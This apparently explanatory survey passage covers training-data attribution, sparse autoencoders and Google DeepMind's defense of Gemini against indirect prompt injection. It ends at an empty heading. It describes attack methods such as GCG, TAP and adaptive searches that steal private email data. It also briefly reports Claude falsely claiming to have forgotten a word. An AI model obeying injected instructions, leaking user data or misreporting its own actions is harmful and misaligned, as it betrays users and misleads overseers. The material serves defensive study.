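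Their most surprising result was that a training sentence's influence depended heavily on word order. They invented a fact that the model could not already know, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." They then wrote possible training sentences and estimated how much each would help the model complete this one. Rewordings kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia," the influence dropped sharply. Deleting the words about the presidency from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

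Translation showed the same effect. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, putting the Mandarin before the English in the most influential texts cut their influence by at least a factor of ten.

The researchers suggest that a transformer's lower layers represent the words it has read and its upper layers compute the words it is about to predict. Training on the reversed sentence would then update knowledge of Pfaff in different layers from those that produce the name. This hypothesis concerns small updates to the finished model. Over a full training run, a model might still learn to connect the two orders in ways that influence functions cannot detect.

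The word-order effect and the recovery of famous quotations also appeared in the 810-million-parameter model. A university group with a model of that size and its training data could have found both. Only the shift from shared words to shared themes needed larger models.

Several limits apply to all of these results:

- The researchers studied only pretrained models, although the answers came from a fine-tuned assistant. They were tracing how a response entered the model's repertoire, which does not explain why the assistant chose it.
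- That assistant ran on a larger model than any of the four they analyzed, and they were unsure how far the findings carry over to it.
- They counted influence only through the MLP layers and scanned only a fraction of the pretraining data, at least 10 million texts for most experiments.

### Later methods

Outsiders cannot rerun the 2023 study, because Anthropic has not released the four models or their training data. Later researchers built other versions of the method for models and data they could use. Most focused on the training gradients, which had taken the most compute in the 2023 study.

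Query batching shares the gradient calculation among many queries, but a new batch means computing every gradient again. The alternative is to compute each training gradient once, compress it and store it. The method LoGra, from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), does this by random projection. If V is the gradient for one layer, with P rows and M columns, LoGra stores

Ṽ = R_outᵀ V R_in,

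where R_out and R_in are tables of random numbers with far fewer columns than V has rows or columns. On average, dot products between compressed gradients match those between the originals. The LoGra researchers wanted to credit or pay the people whose writing trains language models. They used a computing cluster at Carnegie Mellon University and found accuracy competitive with methods that take more compute.

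Grosse and colleagues had doubted that such compression would work. Multiplying by the inverse curvature makes most directions in the gradient about equally important, so there may be no small set of directions to keep. Later results partly support their doubt, since projection works but reduces accuracy. In *LoRIF*, a 2026 study by researchers at EPFL in Switzerland and two American universities, accuracy on a small model kept improving as the compressed gradients got larger.

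In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind used projection to search an entire pretraining corpus. They trained their own 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million passages. Storing the full gradients for every passage would take nearly 6 million terabytes at two bytes per number. Their method, TrackStar, stores 65,536 numbers per passage, for an index of 87 terabytes.

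They asked the model about 5,400 facts and looked for the passages behind each answer. Since they could not retrain the model for each passage, they trained the finished model for one step on a passage that TrackStar had found and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answer. The top ten passages raised it by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for passages from BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. But BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first result always states the fact and 0.5 if the second always does, was 0.687, compared with 0.338 for TrackStar.

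The passages that most affect a model's answer are often not the ones that state the fact. Some influential passages only make a kind of answer more likely, for example by mentioning the same city or a similar surname. This supports the 2023 decision to scan unfiltered data, because the keyword filter Grosse and colleagues tried first was a variant of BM25. The two rankings also moved closer together as Chang and colleagues scaled from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, which fits the 2023 finding that influential texts become more relevant in larger models.

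The Google team also found that a method can succeed on a small search and fail on a large one. They rebuilt TRAK, an earlier attribution method, and gave it 300 candidate sentences per fact, as earlier researchers had. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, but it fell to 0.001 when TRAK searched 19.6 million sentences. Most of the drop occurred because of how TRAK computes gradients and because it does not rescale them to equal length. Without rescaling, long, irrelevant texts can outrank relevant ones.

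*LoRIF* matched or exceeded LoGra's accuracy with up to 20 times less storage. In one test, reading compressed gradients from disk took 96% of LoGra's query time. *LoRIF* replaces each layer's compressed table with one column and one row whose product approximates it, so a 32 × 32 table of 1,024 numbers becomes 64 numbers. This made it possible to search 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus, a public 70-billion-parameter model.

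*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, the 2025 paper that compared EK-FAC with LiSSA, also addressed a gap in the 2023 study by tracing a fine-tuned model's answers back to its pretraining data. Its researchers, mainly at Zhejiang University, assumed that fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to their pretrained values. Under that assumption, the influence formula has two inverse curvature matrices, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning, and EK-FAC approximates both. The multi-stage formula beat the single-stage one on a test of tracing facts. The researchers also found that MLP layers contribute proportionally more influence than attention layers, so leaving attention out, as Grosse and colleagues did, may lose less than it seems.

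Other researchers have changed the query, which is usually a specific answer, so the search tends to return texts with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the answer with a direction in the model's internal activations that stands for a trait, such as "evil." The team, mostly at the nonprofits FAR.AI and EleutherAI, fine-tuned two open-weight models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on data that was half harmful. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuned again. This retraining test is impractical for pretraining, but fine-tuning on so little data takes little compute. Filtering with Concept Influence reduced the trait more than filtering with ordinary influence functions.

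The 20-fold speed-up in that paper comes from a simpler method, a vector filter that scores each example by how strongly its activations point in the chosen direction. The filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to compute the curvature. The filter worked well when the harmful data resembled the trait, but it sometimes failed completely on data whose only flaw was arithmetic mistakes.

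The software has also improved. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a library that can store a layer's gradient either as a full table or as the inputs and output gradients that produce it. The second form is exact, and it is smaller for short texts. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs in the earlier example, a 512-token text takes about 10 million numbers instead of 67 million. The library uses whichever form needs less arithmetic for each step. On average, it ran 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

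| Method | Who ran it | Largest model | Training text | Storage or computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, 2023 | Anthropic, University of Toronto | 52 billion, internal | 10 million or more pretraining texts | All gradients again for each batch of queries |
| TrackStar | Google DeepMind | 8 billion, trained for the study | All 365 million pretraining passages | 87-terabyte index |
| Multi-stage EK-FAC | Zhejiang University and others | 3 billion, public | Pretraining texts similar to the query | Two 80-gigabyte GPUs |
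| LoRIF | EPFL and others | 70 billion, public | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | Up to 20 times less storage than LoGra |
| Concept Influence | FAR.AI, EleutherAI and others | 8 billion, public | Small fine-tuning sets | About 19 minutes per 1,000 examples, plus curvature |
| dattri-LLM | University of Illinois, Google | 110 billion | 512 texts, as a speed test | Four 141-gigabyte GPUs |

Outsiders can now compute influence functions on models larger than Anthropic's. But the two largest entries involve fine-tuning data and a speed test, so neither checks the 2023 finding about themes in pretraining data.

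### Whether attribution can guide training

Developers could use influence scores to choose training data if the scores are accurate. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how accurate the scores are and how accurate they need to be for this purpose.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that follow a training run step by step, which avoids assuming that the loss has settled. Suppose the model saw example z at step s, and training ended at step T. The estimated effect of leaving z out of that step on the loss for a test example v is

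η_s ∇L(v, θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_(T−1) H_(T−1)) … (I − η_(s+1) H_(s+1))] ∇L(z, θ_s),

where η_t is the learning rate, which sets the size of step t, and H_t is the curvature at that step. Each factor in the brackets carries the change through one more step of training.

This formula assumes that developers train with the simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent. Most use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to its past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both formulas with the true effect, which they measured by leaving the example out of one step and retraining from there. For GPT-2, the rank correlation with the true effect was 0.37–0.48 for the old formula and 0.73–0.84 for the new one, depending on the learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67.

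Even the corrected scores are therefore unreliable in some realistic settings. The errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training, which is discouraging for tracing long pretraining runs. For choosing data, looking a few steps ahead often worked as well as following the whole run, or better.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), at the data-curation company DatologyAI and the University of Illinois, needed much less accuracy. In *Follow the Gradient*, they wanted to remove harmless-looking fine-tuning examples that weaken a model's safety training. Since they only had to rank the examples, they dropped LoRIF's curvature correction and used gradients from only the last four blocks of the network. They scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight GPUs.

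They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest in direction to those of unsafe responses. When they fine-tuned models on the rest, the success rate of GCG, an automated search for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, fell by up to 22%, and the models' other abilities stayed largely the same or improved. Asking a language model to judge which examples were unsafe worked less well.

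This is evidence that the filter works, but not that its scores measure influence. The 2023 study found that different layers carry different kinds of influence and that the upper layers respond mostly to wording, so using only the last four blocks probably misses some influence. On the test that Reddy and colleagues used to pick four blocks, their scores ranked a relevant example above an irrelevant one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A crude ranking can still be useful for removing a fifth of a large dataset.

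Pretraining is a harder case because a model may gain nothing more from a text that influenced it earlier. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that developers should use attribution there to discover what kinds of text are worth training on. A ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it, but a general property of good or bad text could guide later runs without new influence calculations.

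Their main example is an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Targeting toxic passages instead of whole documents worked much better. When the researchers penalized models for learning from these passages, about 2% of all tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

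Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that a toxic-word classifier that needs little compute might have done as well, once the compute spent on EK-FAC is counted. They propose that other researchers use attribution to derive rules for selecting text, apply the rules to a new body of text, and compare the results with those of simpler selectors. Each side would get the same total compute, including what it took to discover the rules. If the simpler selectors do as well, their case for steering pretraining by attribution fails. Matlin and colleagues ran no experiments of their own.

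## Sparse autoencoders: from small models to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for examining the inside of a trained model, whereas influence functions connect its outputs to its training data. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Researchers want to identify concepts from these numbers, but a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. In a small model that Anthropic studied, one neuron (one position in the list) responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

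One explanation is superposition. A network may store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of neurons. The concepts rarely interfere because only a few are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to recover these directions, which researchers call features.

### How the method works

The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of F feature activations:

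f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i), for i = 1 to F,

where w_i and b_i are learned weights. Taking the larger of zero and the sum, an operation known as ReLU, switches a feature off when its sum is negative. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions d_i plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i.

Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over many activations:

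‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature activations to zero. It includes the length of d_i because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions.

For example, suppose a layer has three neurons and the autoencoder has learned four features: (1, 0, 0) for computer code, (0, 1, 0) for legal text, (0, 0, 1) for bridges and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for French. The constant is zero. A French text about a bridge might produce the activation

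(1.2, 1.6, 5) = 5 × (0, 0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0).

The first neuron responds to both code and French, so its value alone is ambiguous. The autoencoder could also rebuild this activation exactly from code, legal text and bridges, with strengths 1.2, 1.6 and 5. Those strengths add up to 7.8, while those of the two correct features add up to 7, so the penalty is lower for the correct answer.

The penalty also makes feature strengths too low. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the two features have strengths 4.5 and 1.5 instead of 5 and 2, because lowering the strengths reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. This effect, called shrinkage, became one of the problems that researchers tried to fix at scale.

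Real features come without labels. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and infer what it represents.

### From neuroscience to language models

Sparse coding began outside AI. In 1993 Mallat and Zhang represented signals as combinations of a few items from an oversized dictionary. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned such a dictionary from photographs of natural scenes, and its entries resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Olshausen also coauthored a 2021 paper that applied dictionary learning to transformers.

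In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The team came from EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, all small organizations. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from sample texts and then use the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

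By this measure, the features were easier to interpret than single neurons, random directions or the output of two standard statistical decompositions. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. Many scores were also modest. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

Weeks later, on October 4, 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a one-layer transformer. The model was simpler than Pythia, but the autoencoders were much larger, with up to 131,072 features and 8 billion training activations. The autoencoders in Cunningham and colleagues' main comparison had about a thousand features. Bricken and colleagues found that more training data made the features subjectively sharper. They chose sparse autoencoders over stronger dictionary methods partly because sparse autoencoders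 could be trained on very large datasets.

Anthropic published an influential paper on superposition in 2022. Outside researchers responded with interim reports on sparse autoencoders, which Bricken and colleagues credit as independent work, while Anthropic developed the same remedy in parallel. Academics therefore didn't simply invent the method and leave a lab to scale it up.

### What went wrong at larger sizes

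In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model its customers were then using. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on activations from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

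Many of the features never activated. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports the same problem at OpenAI, where the team trained an autoencoder on GPT-4. Both teams counted a feature as dead if it did not activate for 10 million tokens.

| Model studied | Features | Dead | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
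| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's autoencoder had about half as many features as Anthropic's largest, yet more of them worked.

A dead feature is hard to revive. Its output is zero for every input, so a small change to its weights leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient is then zero as well, and training has nothing to follow. Bricken and colleagues had dealt with this by periodically resetting dead features to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues made three changes:

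- **Top-k activation.** The encoder keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, which makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary. Suppose that the encoder in the earlier example detects each feature by its decoder direction. The four features then score 1.2, 1.6, 5 and 2, and with k = 2 only bridges and French remain, at their full strengths of 5 and 2. This removes shrinkage and lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly.
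- **Matched initialization.** Each feature starts with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, so at first it detects the pattern that it writes.
- **An auxiliary loss.** Training takes the error that the working features leave behind and asks a few hundred of the dead ones to predict it. This gives them a gradient, and it adds only about 10% to the compute.

Most of the reduction in dead features came from the last two changes. Without any such measures, up to 90% of features died in OpenAI's tests.

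None of these ideas was entirely new. Makhzani and Frey had published the top-k activation in 2013. The auxiliary loss resembled a technique that Anthropic had described in January 2024, and Anthropic developed the matched initialization at about the same time as OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues had already kept their encoder and decoder matched throughout training. The 90% figure came from a 2-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-2 small, a public model, so the problem arose with large autoencoders and did not require a frontier model.

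Researchers outside the frontier labs could also use the recipe at small sizes. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied top-k autoencoders to embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts. Reconstruction error fell smoothly as the number of features grew, and no features were dead at the end of training.

### The compute behind a large autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has only two layers, but they can be very large. If each activation had 4,096 numbers (OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4), an encoder and decoder with 16 million features would need about 131 billion weights, two and a half times as many parameters as the largest model in Anthropic's influence-function study. Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens. Saving one activation of that size per token, at two bytes per number, would take about 330 terabytes. The alternative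 is to rerun the language model whenever training needs more activations.

OpenAI split its largest autoencoder into 512 parts, which had to exchange results for each token to find the k largest activations overall. The common methods of splitting language models by layer did not help because the autoencoder has so few layers. The team wrote special routines that skip activations equal to zero, and estimated that a naive implementation could be ten times slower at the largest sizes. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among Anthropic researchers, describes the engineering, rather than the relatively simple mathematics, as the real challenge.

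Larger autoencoders also need more training data. Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the loss to settle grows roughly as F^0.65, where F is the number of features. Going from 1 million to 16 million features therefore takes about 6 times as many tokens. Each token also takes 16 times as much arithmetic, so the total compute rises nearly 100 times. OpenAI did not have enough compute to train the 16-million-feature autoencoder until its loss settled.

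Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Finding them all with their methods, across every layer, would take much more compute than training the model itself.

The GPT-4 autoencoder also lost a good deal of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero ruins the model so thoroughly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

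### What the large autoencoders found

Templeton and colleagues reported features for specific people and places and for abstract ideas such as sarcasm. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the training data contained only text. One feature activated both on code with security flaws and on general discussion of them. The rarer a concept was in the data, the larger the autoencoder had to be to contain a feature for it. Finding that relationship required autoencoders of several sizes.

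They also changed features by hand to test whether the model used them. Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone for money. When the researchers set a feature for scam emails to ten times its highest observed value, it wrote one. In another test, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude falsely claimed that it had. When the researchers strengthened a feature for internal conflict, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

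This is good evidence that some features affect behavior, but a feature's label can be misleading. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside reader's notes, objects that most of the feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge. Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that many GPT-4 features did not yet have a single clear meaning when judged on random examples. Templeton and colleagues warned that a feature for deception does not prove that the model lies, only that it has the concept.

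### What outsiders received and what they could not train

Training an autoencoder requires the model's activations, so outsiders can study Claude or GPT-4 this way only through what the companies publish. OpenAI released its code, autoencoders for GPT-2 small and a website for browsing the GPT-4 features. A commenter on Steven Casper's critique *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024) pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests but "can't run the scaling experiment."

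Google DeepMind did much more to close this gap. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released autoencoders for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The paper cites the cost of training a full set as one reason so little of this research happened outside industry. The project used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and saved about 20 petabytes of activations. Its autoencoders used JumpReLU, which turns a feature off unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

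Using the public autoencoders took far less compute than training new ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists papers that applied the method to unlearning, classification, refusals, selecting training data and studying how models represent different languages. Independent researchers could also test how useful the features were, and several results were negative.

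### The dispute over practical value

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoder features as inputs to classifiers. Its co-authors included Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had also worked on Gemma Scope. The features at first seemed useful for detecting bad data and misleading patterns in datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, members of the team wrote that promising results had repeatedly misled them until they found a strong enough baseline.

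Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had made larger autoencoders one of its two main goals in 2024, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples how much weight to give each number in the activation. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks from those in training.

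The linear probe scored 0.999 on this test, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training examples. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new attacks. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of that gap. A linear probe also did worse on the reconstructed activations than on the originals, which shows that the autoencoders were discarding relevant information.

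The team had expected the opposite because they thought a classifier with a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. They decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They did not call the method useless. They had used one feature to discover that only their harmless examples contained questions, an accident that could have misled any classifier. Correcting it made the comparison fairer and probably helped the linear probe.

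Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoder features in a test on biology-related misuse, when its classifier used each feature's strongest response anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues saw little benefit from using the strongest response, perhaps because Gemma already gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message. They also suspected that a probe that could combine information across the prompt would match the autoencoder.

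Much of the disagreement depends on whether researchers already know what they are looking for. If they have a well-defined target and plenty of labeled examples, the evidence favors linear probes, which also take much less compute. Autoencoders may still help when labels are scarce or the problem is unexpected. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, had not predicted that the internal-conflict feature would matter in the forgetting test. When they built probes from the same few examples they had used to find features, most failed to steer the model as intended.

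Other work questions whether the features are the model's real concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data they had built. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) casts doubt on automated scores of the kind that Cunningham and colleagues used. If a network with random weights can score as well as a trained one, a high score is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

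Google DeepMind nevertheless released a larger set of autoencoders in December 2025, in response to a surge of research that used them to explain complex behavior. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes versions for chat models, which the earlier harmful-request test had shown to matter, and transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input and help researchers trace a computation through several steps. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirmed that basic research on such tools was still a lower priority for the team.

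*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) has already used the new set to study how fine-tuning changes a model. Few researchers could have produced the set themselves. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, according to Endigest, a site that automatically summarizes company blogs.

The startup Goodfire has shown that collecting activations from a very large open-weight model no longer requires a frontier lab. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company modified software that serves models to users to gather 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. That is less than a tenth of the number OpenAI used for GPT-4.

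## Gemini: published attacks run continuously during development

Automated red-teaming can work without the internal activations that sparse autoencoders need. A program writes an input, checks the model's response and tries again. Google DeepMind did this to its own Gemini models, mostly with attacks that other researchers had published, and described the work in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

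In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions that conflict with what the user or developer wants. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides them in material that the model reads while doing a task, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The user may have done nothing unusual. Greshake and colleagues, mainly at Saarland University and the CISPA research center in Germany, described the danger for real applications in 2023.

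### Where the attacks came from

The idea of attacking one language model with another came from a company. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, had a model write test questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier found tens of thousands of offensive replies. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attacker OpenAI trained by self-play, lists both this work and the Gemini paper among earlier methods that prompt an attacker model or train it on narrow goals.

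Other researchers treated the attack as a search problem. GCG, which Reddy and colleagues used to test their filtered models, changes a string a few tokens at a time and uses the model's gradients to choose the changes. Its output usually looks like gibberish, and the attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradients.

Mehrotra and colleagues at Yale University and the company Robust Intelligence published Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) in 2023. The attack needs only the target model's replies. An attacker model writes several rewordings of a prompt. An evaluator model discards any that drift off topic, the target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers. The few prompts with the best scores become the starting points for the next round. The resulting prompts are ordinary sentences, which makes them harder to filter out.

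### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The simplest way to test a defense is to collect attacks that worked in the past and count how many still work. This is quick and makes models easy to compare, but it doesn't account for attackers who try something else when an attack fails. If a developer has trained the model on similar attacks, a low success rate may also only mean that the model has learned to recognize them.

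In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches with the defense switched on and keeps whatever gets past it. In 2020, in research on image classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against 13 published defenses and got around all of them. Language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues broke 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

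A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, so it can catch random-looking strings like those GCG produces but is much less likely to catch a fluent paragraph written by another model. A developer who tested the filter only against GCG-style strings would greatly overestimate how well it works.

### The test scenario

In Google DeepMind's scenario, Gemini acts as an assistant that can read and send email through function calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and other software carries out. The user's conversation with Gemini contains private information. The attacker cannot see the conversation and can only send the user an email. When the user asks for help that involves reading the inbox, Gemini also reads the attacker's email. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the private information to the attacker.

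This goal suits a test that runs many times because it is a matter of fact whether the information was sent, whereas judging whether a reply is harmful can be difficult. The goal also reflects what would hurt a real user.

The team ran four attack methods against each model. Three of them show how the methods differ in what they change and in what they assume the attacker knows:

- **Actor-critic** uses an attacker model to write an injection. The system under attack returns a score for how likely the injection is to succeed, and the attacker model revises the text to raise the score.
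- **Beam search** starts with a blunt request for the information and appends random tokens. It keeps the additions that make success more probable and drops the others.
- **TAP** searches through ordinary language, as actor-critic does, but sees only the text that the target produces. Mehrotra and colleagues had used it to draw out content that violates a model's safety policies, and Google DeepMind adapted it to steal information.

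Actor-critic and beam search need probabilities from inside the system, which a developer always has but an outside attacker may not. This access makes the test harder for the model. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, an earlier description of the same framework, reports that the team designed the attacks to be as strong as possible.

Each method produces a final injection, which the team tests on a diverse set of conversation histories. The attack success rate is the share of those histories in which private information leaks. To score well, an injection therefore has to work across conversations that contain different private information.

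The team ran this suite repeatedly as it developed new versions of Gemini. Each new model needs a fresh search, which is practical only because the process is automated.

### Defenses added from outside

The paper compared eight defenses that leave the model's weights unchanged. Some change what the model reads. Spotlighting, for example, marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request, and another defense adds a warning not to follow instructions found in the data. Paraphrasing rewrites the untrusted text, which can break an attack that depends on exact wording. Others look for signs of an attack, as the perplexity filter does, or ask the model whether its own response is safe.

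Several of these defenses worked well against attacks that had not been designed to beat them, but spotlighting and self-reflection became much less effective when the attack search ran against the defended system (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company warned that testing defenses only on static attacks can give a false sense of security.

All eight defenses were easy to add, and the search could treat each one as part of the target. A warning, for instance, is fixed text, so the attacker model only has to find wording that works despite it.

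### Retraining the model

Google DeepMind also used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it. The team generated injections for a large set of realistic scenarios with the automated attacks, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore the injected instructions and carry out the user's original request.

The desired answer has to complete the original task, because if training rewarded only resistance to attacks, a model could score perfectly by refusing to read email at all. The model also has to learn when to act on instructions in a document, since legitimate documents often contain them. A user who asks for a summary of a recipe wants the model to report the steps, while a user who asks it to follow a checklist in a shared file wants it to carry them out.

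On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate fell from 92% to 18% after the retraining. Averaged over the attack methods in the paper's main comparison, the drop was 47 percentage points. Shi and colleagues call this a 47% reduction, but the figure matches the average difference in percentage points rather than a relative reduction.

The drop on the fixed set was 74 points, much more than the average of 47. A search that finds new attacks that work on the retrained model could explain a gap in this direction. The average can also mislead, because a real attacker can choose the method that works best. If three methods succeeded 10%, 20% and 80% of the time, their average would be about 37%, but an attacker who tried all three would soon settle on the one that works 80% of the time.

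Google DeepMind reported that the retraining did not significantly affect Gemini's performance on normal tasks, which makes it a more attractive defense than one that blocks useful work. But the company acknowledged that no model is completely immune, and said it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

The retraining went into the models that Google released. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* credits training on adversarial data with significantly improving the defenses of Gemini 2.5, and lists five further layers in the product:

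- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in the data;
- reminders to the model, placed around the untrusted content, to stay with the user's task;
- removal of suspicious links and of external images, since loading an image can send data to whoever controls its address;
- a request for the user's confirmation before certain risky actions;
- notices that tell users when Google has blocked an attack.

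Some of these layers limit the damage after the model has failed. For example, a confirmation request can stop a hijacked model from sending an email, as long as the user reads the request. The attack success rate of the model alone therefore overstates the risk to someone using the whole product, by an amount that depends on how well the layers resist adaptive attacks.

### How many tries the attacker gets

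An attacker who can send one email can usually send twenty. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts succeeds at least once about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
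|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 36% | 83% | over 99% |

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. Two developers could both report 5%, one for a single attempt and the other for the best of 20. In the second case, each attempt has only about a 0.26% chance of success, roughly a twentieth of the first model's rate.

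The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts may not be. If a model always failed in 5% of situations and never failed in the rest, its average failure rate would be 5%, but 20 attempts in the same situation would still succeed only 5% of the time. If attempts are independent within each situation but some situations are riskier than others, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts lies between 5% and 64%.

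However, an attacker who can watch the target respond could succeed more than 64% of the time, because seeing why one attempt failed can help improve the next. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker model that refined its attacks in sequence succeeded more often than one that used the same number of queries on independent attempts.

### Tests by outsiders

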